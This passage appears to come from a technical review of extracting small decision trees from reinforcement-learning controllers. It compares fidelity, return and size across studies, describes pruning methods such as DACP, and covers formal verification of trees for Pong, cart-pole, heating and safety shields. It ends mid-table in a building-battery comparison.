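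TreeC was less successful on harder tasks. On a simulated power grid, where lower scores are better, it scored 19.2, compared with 14.4 for predictive control with perfect forecasts. One reinforcement-learning algorithm scored 16.2 after Ruddick excluded its failed training runs, and another averaged 120.9. In a 2022 competition to manage batteries in several buildings, TreeC came seventh, one place behind a predictive controller from the same team. A neural network evolved in a similar way came second. Ruddick notes that a small tree can return only as many different actions as it has leaves.

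In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues had already tested TreeC on four reproductions of household electrical systems, with real batteries and solar panels but simulated loads for car charging and household consumption. TreeC, predictive control and simple fixed rules had costs within 0.6% of one another. Reinforcement learning cost 25.5% more, but it was still in training.

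The test also showed TreeC's dependence on its simulator. According to Ruddick, the tree for one house had learned from January to March data to charge the battery from midnight onwards. The test ran from April to June, when there was more sun and charging from the grid often wasted money. In simulation, replacing that battery tree with the fixed rule cut TreeC's total cost by €10.50, from about €170. Predictive control suffered from coding errors and missing sensor data, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how the methods would compare if each worked as intended.

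Ruddick's largest comparison covers 500 simulated Belgian homes and doesn't include reinforcement learning. Compared with fixed rules, TreeC saved an average of €82.50 a year and predictive control saved €116.60. TreeC charged cars more reliably than predictive control. The average charge at departure was 93.3% with TreeC and 88.8% with predictive control, and 95% counted as full. But training the trees for a single home took almost six days on 100 processor cores.

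### When copying remains the practical choice

Each method depends on something that an engineer may not have:

| Method | What the user must supply | Guarantee | Where it becomes impractical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vos and Verwer | All states, probabilities and rewards | Best tree of its depth, if the solver finishes | Some problems with only 144 states unfinished after two hours |
| Demirović and colleagues | A deterministic simulator, thresholds and starting states | Best tree for those thresholds and starts | Many variables, fine grids or more than a few conditions |
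| SPOT | All states, probabilities and rewards | Best policy only if a tree of that size can represent it | No useful tree at 7,958 states |
| TreeC | A fast, realistic simulator | None | Days of computing for one home |

Many control tasks have continuous states, which the two table-based methods can handle only after dividing each variable into intervals. The lunar lander has six continuous variables and two leg sensors, so using ten intervals per continuous variable would give four million states, about 500 times as many as in SPOT's largest test.

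Copying also gets more information from each run. An oracle can label every state, so a cart-pole run of 200 steps produces 200 examples for CART. TreeC gets one score for the entire run, and finding which rule was responsible takes trial and error. If the simulator is slow, the task has many variables or the tree needs dozens of rules, extraction is usually the only one of these approaches that finishes in a reasonable time. Extraction is also necessary for understanding an existing controller, since a tree found by direct search contains no information about that controller.

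An engineer who has both an oracle and a fast simulator can extract a tree and then start the search from it. Dhebar and colleagues did much the same when they re-tuned their extracted lunar-lander trees for return. The starting point can matter a lot. On FireWire, the warm start raised SPOT's score at depth 3 from −0.01 to 0.64, even though the starting tree also scored −0.01.

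## What simpler rules cost in fidelity and performance

Every small tree has a size and a return, and a tree that copies an oracle also has a fidelity. Measurements show that fewer rules don't always mean lower fidelity, and that lower fidelity doesn't always mean a lower return. Some trees disagree with their oracle in a fifth of all states and still outperform it, while a tree that almost always agrees can fail early in every run.

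### Harmless errors and fatal ones

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point per step in runs of 1,000 steps, so its oracle has a return of 1,000. In 300 of those steps the robot passes a pillar, where left and right are almost equally good and the worse side costs 0.01 points. In five other steps, the first of them after 100 points, it stands at the edge of a loading ramp, where a wrong turn tips it over and ends the run. Compare two trees:

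| Tree | Errors on the oracle's states | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 300 pillar steps | 70% | 997 |
| B | All 5 ramp steps | 99.5% | 100 |

Tree A can be very small because it needs no rules about which side of each pillar to take. Tree B may have dozens of such rules and lack only the one for the ramp. CART tends to produce trees like B, since 300 states affect its impurity measure far more than five do. Measuring fidelity on tree B's own runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each run has about 100 states and a single error, so fidelity is still about 99%.

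An engineer can predict the loss by multiplying each error's frequency by the points lost each time, as in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*. For tree A this correctly gives 300 × 0.01 = 3 points. For tree B the prediction depends on which policy the frequencies come from. The paper's method takes them from the solved policy, which here passes the ramp five times. If the passes come after 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 points, the predicted loss is 900 + 700 + 500 + 300 + 100 = 2,500 points. This is more than the oracle's whole return, because the method counts five falls when the robot can fall only once. Frequencies from tree B's own runs include only the first fall and give the true loss of 900 points.

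### Copies that agree less and perform better

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted simple models to every state that a network visited in 1,000 runs, instead of the small set of boundary states that Qian and Zhao had used earlier. On the lunar lander, a tree chose the same action as a deep Q-network in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the variables, matched the network in 73.0% of states and achieved 198.4% of its return.

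The ranking of the two models is informative, but the percentages exaggerate the gap. Lunar-lander returns can be negative, so a percentage of the oracle's return means little when that return is close to zero. A third model, linear regression, scored −1,471%, which suggests that the oracle's return was small. If the oracle's return was 50, the tree's was about 23 and the logistic regression's about 99.

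High fidelity can also be uninformative. One network that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its runs, so every model matched it trivially. A fidelity of 90% is impressive only if a model that always chose the oracle's most common action would score much lower.

A larger test comes from Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. Their oracle is a network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by reconnecting equipment at 14 substations, with 219 possible actions. They recorded only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit, then fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 much larger trees. They tested each controller on 100 new runs of up to three weeks:

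| Controller | Fidelity | Mean return | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

Both the tree and the forest outperform the network they copy. The forest's fidelity is 15 points lower than the tree's, yet the two lasted almost the same total number of steps (472,804 and 472,802). They probably act alike in the states they reach when in control, and differ mainly in states that hardly affect performance. In 99.9% of the test states, the tree chose one of the network's three most likely actions.

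Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the improvement. One is that the network picks its actions at random according to its probabilities, while the copies always return the same action for the same state. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness rather than from using trees. The comparison doesn't include a network that always takes its most likely action, which would have tested this.

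### What the return leaves out

Two controllers with the same return can behave very differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) extracted a tree of depth 7 from a network that balances a pole by applying a continuous force. They added noise to the network's actions so that it nearly dropped the pole, and recorded its recoveries. They also gave the tree a variable combining the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, so its return equalled the network's.

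The network applied its force smoothly and held the pole almost still, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force and kept the pole swinging between two angles. The return doesn't reflect this difference because the reward counts only the steps for which the pole stays up. On a real machine, the rapid switching would wear out the motor, so an engineer who cares about wear has to measure it separately or include it in the reward.

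High fidelity can require a very large tree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that coordinate five to seven drones. Fidelity was 78.2% with the drones' raw readings, and using 50 hand-designed variables, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 97.9%. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. This size was acceptable because Farooq and Iqbal wanted trees that a program could check, but a person who spent ten seconds on each rule would need five hours to read the smaller tree.

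### Ten networks and their trees

Ringer and Tokic compared size and return across ten trained networks. They extracted a tree from each with INTERPRETER's method, allowing up to 1,024 leaves. They give every return with a spread:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Lunar lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
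| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree matches its network on swimmer and comes close on several simpler tasks, but it loses 44% of the return on half-cheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic attribute these losses to the leaf limit. Each leaf must return one fixed combination of forces for all the joints, and these two robots have six joints, while swimmer has two. Continuous actions alone can't explain the losses, since swimmer has them too.

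On the ordinary lunar lander, the tree beats the network it was extracted from by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. The network was also weak. It scored 149, well below the 200 that counts as solving the task, so the tree had more room to improve on it.

Whether a tree counts as solving a task can depend on the threshold a study chooses. Ringer and Tokic consider Walker2d solved at a return of 1,500, which their tree reaches, but it falls short of the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues require in their study of 40,000 policies. Kohler and colleagues set the threshold for half-cheetah at 3,000, and Ringer and Tokic's tree for that task scores well above it despite losing almost half of its network's return.

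### Pruning with a floor under the return

Ringer and Tokic then shrank the trees in three ways. Maximum-depth pruning cuts the original tree at ever smaller depths and replaces each removed branch with a leaf that takes the branch's most common action. Maximum-impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf if the states that reach it share nearly the same action. Neither method measures how the tree behaves in closed loop.

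The third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least visited nodes. These nodes usually matter least, but the ones that control the robot on its loading ramp are an exception. DACP therefore runs the pruned tree again and accepts the change only if the return stays above a set minimum.

These test runs take time, so DACP removes nodes in batches. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the first batch has 32 nodes. If the return falls below the floor, DACP halves the batch and tests each half, repeating this until it has isolated the nodes whose removal causes the drop. When no other candidates remain, it tries removing those nodes once more, because the tree around them has changed.

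The floor depends on the unpruned tree's return R₀, the return R after the last accepted change, and two settings, δ and φ:

floor = min( max( R − δ|R₀|, R₀ − (1 − φ)|R₀| ), R₀ − δ|R₀| )

With R₀ = 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, the first change must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the floor for the next change is 182. A series of small losses can lower the return to 160 but no further. If a change happens to raise the return to 230, the next floor is still 190, so one good result doesn't block later pruning. The absolute values make the formula work for tasks with negative returns.

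DACP measures performance losses relative to the unpruned tree, so on half-cheetah it would measure them from the tree's 5,023, not the network's 8,898. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from the formula in the main text. It uses the lower of R − δ|R₀| and R₀ − (1 − φ)|R₀|, which in the example would allow a fall to 160 at the first step, then to 150, and so on without limit. The main-text formula is therefore the better one to reimplement.

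On most tasks, the return declined as the tree shrank, then collapsed once pruning passed a certain point. The three methods gave broadly similar curves, but DACP did best on most tasks and cut the cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On acrobot, pruning sometimes raised the return, occasionally above the unpruned tree's.

### An uneven curve

DACP's results on the lunar lander with continuous actions are much less regular:

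| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves does better than the one with 126, and removing one more leaf lowers its return by 38 points. Some of these differences may be real, since pruning can remove a rule that caused crashes or a leaf that prevented them. A return of 163.5 with a spread of 149.8 probably comes from a mixture of good landings and crashes, so the share of successful landings would be more informative than the average.

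Some of the 43-point difference between 126 and 32 leaves may also be chance. Ringer and Tokic don't state how many runs each average covers. If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 runs, the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. With only 10 runs, it would be smaller than its standard error. Variation between tests also matters for the floor, because DACP can't reliably enforce a tolerance of 10 points if the measured return varies by 30 from one test to the next.

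### Forty thousand small policies

The largest comparison of simple policies, by Kohler and colleagues, covers about 35,000 policies for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were copied from existing networks, which served as oracles, and came in 15 kinds: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four very small neural networks.

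Kohler and colleagues also compared behaviour cloning, DAgger, and Q-DAgger with VIPER's weights as ways of collecting the training states. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both classic control and robots. With DAgger, the copies nearly always matched their oracles on classic control, but on average they fell well short on the robots. On Atari, where they compared only DAgger and Q-DAgger, Q-DAgger did better, though each game had only five repetitions. The average Atari copy was still worse than its oracle.

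Two measures of complexity, running time per action and size in bytes, can rank policies differently. Trees run faster than networks because each decision follows only one path, but a tree can take more bytes than a compact network because its code has to spell out every branch.

For each task and kind of policy, Kohler and colleagues then tested the policy with the highest return on 100 new runs. The best score among thousands of candidates is partly luck, and new runs remove that advantage. No kind of policy had the best trade-off between simplicity and performance on every task. A small neural network had the best trade-off on the lunar lander and a tree had the best on Pong, whichever measure of complexity they used. On the lunar lander, policies could be simpler up to a point without doing worse, and on Pong the most complex policies failed to solve the game.

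The number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a task's policies would be. By Kohler and colleagues' standards, fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables, and half-cheetah, which has 17. None of the copies solved Seaquest, which has 180.

### Counting what a reader has to read

The number of rules and the length of the longest path can also rank trees differently on simplicity. The power-grid tree has 100 rules, one per leaf, and its longest path has 18 tests, whereas a balanced tree of that size would need at most seven. The drone trees have 18 times as many rules but a longest path of only 15 tests.

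Neither the number of rules nor the path length measures how complex each condition is. The cart-pole tree with a single power-law condition has two rules and a path length of one, but that condition contains three variables, two of them squared in a denominator. Counting symbols captures some of this complexity. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules that end in a formula instead of a fixed action, adds the formula's complexity to the number of conditions on the path.

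A symbol count treats "indoor temperature" and "feature 13" as equally complex. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to read than a smaller one with unclear variables. Only tests with people can settle which is easier, and few such tests exist.

### What readers could do with the rules

Bastani and colleagues tested each of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two descriptions of the forest that predicts diabetes risk. One was an extracted tree with 31 nodes, or 16 rules. The other was a shorter rule list, in which the first rule that fits a patient applies. The questions went beyond tracing a single case. One asked which group of patients an anti-smoking campaign should target.

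The students answered significantly more accurately with the tree than with the list (p = 0.02), even though the tree was much larger. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Each line in a rule list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, which a reader has to keep track of, while a tree shows this information in its branches.

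Bastani and colleagues also checked four of the five correct answers against the forest. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the list's answers matched on three. This is surprisingly good for a tree with an F1 score of 0.31, but answering four broad questions is a much easier test than making predictions for individual patients.

For cart-pole, the same students compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules. Two of the three questions were about symmetry, such as whether the action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it shouldn't. The students did at least as well with the tree, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

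Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 participants a cart-pole tree, a decision list and a neural network simplified so that people could work through it by hand. For each model, participants predicted the action in five states and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. When they later saw the full network, they said they would have given up on it.

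These ratings and times don't show how many predictions were correct, and tracing five states is a narrower task than the diabetes questions. Silva and colleagues also trained softened versions of the tree and list using gradients and then hardened them, rather than copying a network. Hardening barely changed the cart-pole tree's return (499.5 against 500), but on the lunar lander it lowered the return from 97.9 to −88. A conventional tree fitted to logged states and actions had a return of only 66.3 on cart-pole.

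Both studies compare one kind of model with another at a fixed size. Neither tested people on trees of 8, 16 and 32 rules extracted from the same controller, so neither measured the point at which an extracted tree becomes too long. The participants in the diabetes study could handle 16 rules with familiar variables, but they were specialists with a minute or two for each question.

### Choosing a size from a measured curve

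Without a general limit, an engineer has to measure what each additional rule gains on the controller in question:

1. Decide how high the return has to be, and how many rules the intended readers can manage.
2. Extract trees of several sizes, for example with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves, and repeat the extraction a few times at each size. Cost-complexity pruning is a cheaper way to get a series of sizes.
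3. Run every tree in closed loop from the same set of starting states. Record the average return, its spread and the share of runs completed.
4. Take the smallest tree that is clearly above the required return.
5. Test that tree again on new runs, as Kohler and colleagues did.

Fidelity belongs on the same graph if the purpose is to explain the oracle. For a replacement, return and completed runs matter more.

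The fourth step often needs more runs than people expect. Suppose the required return for the lunar lander with continuous actions is 200. A rough 95% interval is the average plus or minus twice the spread divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 100 runs, the 1,024-leaf tree has an interval of about 217 to 256 and clearly passes. The 32-leaf tree has an interval of about 188 to 225, so it may or may not pass. If its average stayed at 206.4, it would take about 810 runs to be confident that it passes. In a fast simulator, removing 992 rules is worth the extra runs.

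Measuring the whole range of sizes is also useful, since stopping at the first drop, at 126 leaves, would have missed the 32-leaf tree. In the lunar-lander sweep with power-law conditions, the best re-tuned tree had seven conditions, and both larger and smaller trees did worse. Where the curve flattens, the choice depends on how much the last few points matter. On Pong, VIPER needed 64 rules for a return of 20 and 385 for a return of 21.

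The extraction method can affect how many conditions a tree needs to perform well. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 conditions, trained on two months of data and tested on 14 other days. Trees grown step by step, with branches of different lengths, needed fewer conditions to approach the oracle's reward than full trees, whose branches all have the same depth. If ten rules don't perform well enough, an engineer can try another extraction method before accepting a longer rule set.

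## Using the rules to explain, check or replace the controller

An extracted tree can explain a controller that stays in use, or replace it. The tree is also simpler for a program to check than a neural network. A tree used as an explanation has to match the original controller, including its mistakes, while a replacement only has to control the system well. A proof about the tree does not cover the original controller, so it protects the system only if the tree is in control.

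### Matching the controller or controlling well

Zhou advises choosing either explanation or replacement as the aim and judging the rules by that aim alone. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent* extends this advice to controllers. An explanatory tree is for studying the black box, so its return is irrelevant because nobody will deploy it. A replacement tree should be judged by its return, and the engineer can discard the network afterwards.

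The best tree for explaining a controller may not be the best one for replacing it. Bewley cites an earlier experiment with simulated cars, in which medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest ones. The largest trees were still the better explanations, because they matched the original driving policies on more than 99.9% of unseen examples.

Different aims also call for different training states. VIPER collects states with the tree in control, which suits a tree that will replace the network. The states the network visits are the obvious choice for explaining a network that will stay in use. Bewley also allows for measuring fidelity on states chosen for a particular question, such as those with a critical influence on the return.

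### A tree built only to explain

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, describe a tree that nobody is meant to deploy. They watch a controller run and record its states, actions and rewards, without asking it any questions. Each leaf then predicts the action, the value (the discounted return from that point on) and the change in the state over the next step. The tree chooses its splits by

quality = θ₁ × drop in action impurity + θ₂ × drop in value variance + θ₃ × drop in state-change variance

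Each drop is a fraction of the impurity or variance at the root, so all three are on the same scale. With θ = (1, 0, 0), the splits are the same as CART's. Each leaf also stores how often the controller moves from it to each of the other leaves.

In one test, the controller drives a vehicle along a short road with a wall at each end. A user can read from the tree that the vehicle accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045, and that it would accelerate to the left if its speed were 0.045 or more. To find this second kind of explanation, the algorithm searches the leaves with the other action for the one that needs the smallest change in the state.

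Bewley and Lawry then studied a highly rated network for the lunar lander, using 100,000 recorded steps and a tree with 450 leaves. The task is symmetric, but the network behaves differently on each side in ways that the return alone would not have revealed. Its return is higher when the craft approaches from the left. From the right, the craft swings wider and sometimes misses the landing zone, and then has to shuffle along the ground. The network also overshoots when correcting a tilt to one side but not the other.

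Reading 450 rules one by one is impractical, so Bewley and Lawry plotted the tree's predictions for two variables at a time. Some of the flight paths in these plots are simulated from the leaves' predictions, so an engineer who wanted to fix the network should first fly it from both sides to confirm the fault.

### Turning rules into inequalities

Checking a tree requires a model of how the system responds. Suppose that in each step the house follows

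next indoor temperature = 0.9 × indoor + 0.1 × outdoor + heat

where heat is 3 with the heating on and 0 with it off, and the outdoor temperature stays between −10 and 10 °C. The engineer wants to prove that an indoor temperature between 17 and 23 °C never leaves that range.

Each rule of the three-leaf heating tree is a set of linear inequalities, and so is the model once the action is fixed. For each rule, a solver looks for a state that is within the range, satisfies the rule's conditions and leads to a next temperature outside the range:

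| Rule | Next indoor temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold house: on | 17.3 to 22.0 °C | passes |
| Warm house, frost: on | 20.0 to 23.7 °C | fails |
| Warm house, no frost: off | 18.0 to 21.7 °C | passes |

The solver returns a counterexample for the second rule, in which a house at 23 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors warms to 23.7 °C. The rule keeps the heating on in frost however warm the house is. The engineer can split the rule so that the heating turns off above 22 °C indoors. The highest temperature after one step is then 22.8 °C, and all four rules pass. Every step now ends within the range assumed for the start of the next, so the proof covers a run of any length.

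Neural networks are harder to check than small decision trees, which divide the states into a few boxes. For a network, a solver may have to consider a separate linear formula for each combination of active neurons.

### The fault in the Pong tree

Bastani and colleagues applied this method to a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the model is piecewise linear. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Since the same argument applies after each return, this would mean that the paddle never misses.

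VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes, or 16 rules, that played perfectly in tests. But the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction must have introduced it.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a condition at the top of the tree to select a safer action in the faulty region. The other makes the paddle one unit longer and keeps the rules unchanged. They used the solver to prove that either repair is enough, and each check took less than five seconds.

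For the Atari version of Pong, they had no model of the game, so they checked only robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the action changes. For each leaf whose action differs from the one chosen in a given state, a linear program finds the distance to the nearest state that reaches that leaf. The smallest of these distances is the safety margin. With the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states.

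The network verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But it was checking a separately trained network that takes the same seven inputs as the tree, because the tree's own oracle works on images. The times therefore compare trees with networks in general, rather than this tree with the network it copies. Limiting a tree's size makes it quicker to check as well as easier to read. The larger DAgger tree, with 7,967 nodes, took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

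Robustness is a weaker property than safety. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate a safety requirement as small errors accumulate over a long run.

### What the cart-pole proofs leave out

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a decision tree for the cart-pole task keeps the pole up, and the proof took 1.5 seconds to compute. It covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step run and uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

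A controller is stable if it makes the system settle at its target. Neither the extracted tree nor its network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to an oracle from classical control theory and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. They proved that this tree brings the system to rest from any state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of the target. This proof also relies on an approximation of the physics, though a more accurate one.

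A later paper, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), extends the proofs to longer runs. The method starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, calculates where each piece goes in one step, draws a new box around the result and repeats. The new boxes are slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

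On cart-pole, if a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it ten steps back and starts half of the tree's further training runs there. This raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On mountain car with continuous force, it turned a tree that failed the check into one that provably reaches the goal in 53 of 60 attempts. The trees were trained with reinforcement learning rather than extracted from another controller, but the method accepts any tree whose conditions each test a single variable.

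None of the cart-pole trees with a near-maximal return passed the check for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, but a good average over test runs doesn't prove that a tree will always keep the pole up, since the runs may miss the rare starting states that lead to a fall.

### When a proof also covers the network

In the VIPER paper, Bastani and colleagues propose the tree as the controller to verify and use, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the Pong network has other faults. Bewley criticises the paper for analysing the tree to prove properties of the black box. That criticism applies to a user who verifies the tree and then runs the network. Doing so would be a mistake because the tree can fail where the network is safe, as in the Pong counterexample, and the network can fail where the tree is safe.

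A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the two are exactly equivalent. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a network into such a tree, verify the tree and keep the network in operation. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole. Like other exact conversions, this one needs the network's weights, so it doesn't work on a black box.

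### A heating tree checked leaf by leaf

The building controller in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* shows what a partial proof can do. The tree chooses the temperature setting for a zone of an office building, and the check has three parts:

- If the zone is too warm, the setting must be below the current temperature.
- If the zone is too cold, the setting must be above it.
- If the zone is comfortable, it should probably stay so.

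A program checks the first two requirements by finding the range of temperatures each leaf covers and comparing it with the leaf's setting. If a leaf fails, the program replaces that leaf's setting with the middle of the comfort range.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 600 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected for warm zones | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected for cold zones | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

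In the Tucson tree, 88 of the 1,646 rules would have failed to heat a cold zone properly, and nobody would have found them all by reading the rules. These trees have no depth limit and are far too long to serve as explanations, but a program can easily check and correct them.

The third requirement has not been proved. The percentages come from sampling likely states and predicting the temperature 15 minutes ahead with a model learned from the building's data, so they apply to single steps rather than whole days. If each of the 32 steps in an eight-hour day independently had a 94.6% chance of staying comfortable, the chance of a day without failures would be only 17%. Real failures probably cluster on a few difficult days, so the true figure may be much higher.

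In simulated January weather, the trees saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's default controller. The best earlier learning method saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The trees also took 0.19 milliseconds per decision instead of 326 milliseconds, which matters for the small computers that run building equipment.

### Starting from a controller that is already correct

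Some controllers are built by synthesis tools and are guaranteed safe. The tools use a model of the system to calculate, for every state on a grid, all the actions that keep it safe, and store them in a lookup table that can have millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns these tables into decision trees while preserving the guarantee.

Growing the tree until every leaf is pure, with no size limit and no pruning, makes it match the controller's table in every state, so the proof for the table also holds for the tree. This works because the table lists every state. A neural network with continuous inputs has no such list, and a tree that matches it on a million sampled states can still differ on a state outside the sample.

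The trees can still be small because a safe controller often permits more than one action in the same state. Suppose only "on" is allowed below 19 °C, only "off" above 22 °C, and either in between. A tree that keeps all the permitted actions needs three leaves, while one that keeps a single action per state needs only two if it switches once, at a temperature between 19 and 22 °C. Choosing an action at random for each state in between may require dozens of leaves.

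dtControl therefore makes the choice while the tree is growing. At each node, it gives every state whichever of its permitted actions is most common among the states there, and it counts again after each split. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, improve on this by scoring each possible split according to how far the states on each side share permitted actions. A node becomes a leaf as soon as all its states have one action in common, which *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) calls safe early stopping.

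The table below gives the number of rules. "Smallest action" means choosing, before growing the tree, the permitted action with the smallest norm, which is the one closest to zero:

| System | States | All actions kept | Smallest action | dtControl 2020 | dtControl 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 56 | 6 | 4 |
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 8,649 | 2,704 | 4 | 4 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 677 | 115 | 62 |
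| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 282 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 95,417 | 21,598 | 15,750 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 690 | 98 | 49 |

The ten-room building has heaters in only two rooms. Its four rules act as two thermostats, each turning on a heater when the temperature in one particular room is at most 20.625 °C, so the owner needs temperature sensors in two rooms instead of ten. The truck's tree is unreadable no matter how dtControl chooses the actions.

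Dropping permitted actions can hurt performance. The cruise controller has to avoid hitting the car in front and, as a secondary aim, stay close to it. Its two-rule tree slows the car to the minimum speed, which is safe but doesn't help it stay close. Ashok and colleagues also found a tree with 11 nodes, or six rules, that keeps every permitted action. Its conditions are formulas they derived from the equations of motion, so building it required an expert.

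For some goals, dropping actions can break the guarantee. For example, a robot may have to reach a door and be allowed to walk or wait at each step. If the tree always outputs "wait", the robot never gets there. Ashok and colleagues suggest making sure in advance that every permitted action brings the system closer to its goal.

The guarantee also depends on the model describing the system as intended. A small tree for the cruise controller made the car slow down when the car in front was far away, which led Ashok and colleagues to an error in the model. The proof was valid only for that incorrect model.

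### Explaining what the network is not allowed to do

A network can remain the controller and still have a safety guarantee if a second program, called a shield, blocks dangerous actions and lets the network choose among the rest. A shield is usually another huge lookup table, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a hierarchy of decision trees.

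The top tree sorts states into four classes: safe, critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) and unsafe (the violation has already happened). For a critical or dangerous state, another tree explains which actions the shield allows. If the user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program lists likely sequences of events that lead from that action to a violation. For example, a vehicle 4 metres from an obstacle is in a critical state because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. It has to brake because the distance is less than 5 metres. If it kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away after one step, too close to stop in time.

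How much the hierarchy reduces tree size depends on the task. In the largest highway example, the shield's table has 232,216 entries and a single tree for it has 555 nodes. The top tree of the hierarchy has 57 nodes, and the trees below it average 45. In the simplest highway example, the single tree and the top tree both have seven nodes, so the hierarchy gives no reduction.

These explanations match the shield exactly, while trees extracted from a network rarely match the network exactly. But the explanations cover only the shield's part of the behaviour. They explain why the vehicle may not accelerate, but if both braking and changing lanes are allowed, they can't explain why the network prefers one. The method also needs a model of the environment that is small enough to analyse completely. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study for future work.

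### Two trees for one battery

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare explaining a controller with replacing it on the same system. The building is an office with solar panels and a battery on a research campus in Karlsruhe. They trained networks on data from the summer of 2024 and extracted a tree from the best one, limiting it to a depth of five and therefore to 32 rules. They also fitted a tree to the recorded behaviour of the existing controller, whose logic they didn't have.

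| Controller | Profit compared with the existing controller |
|---|---|
| Network | €568.49 |
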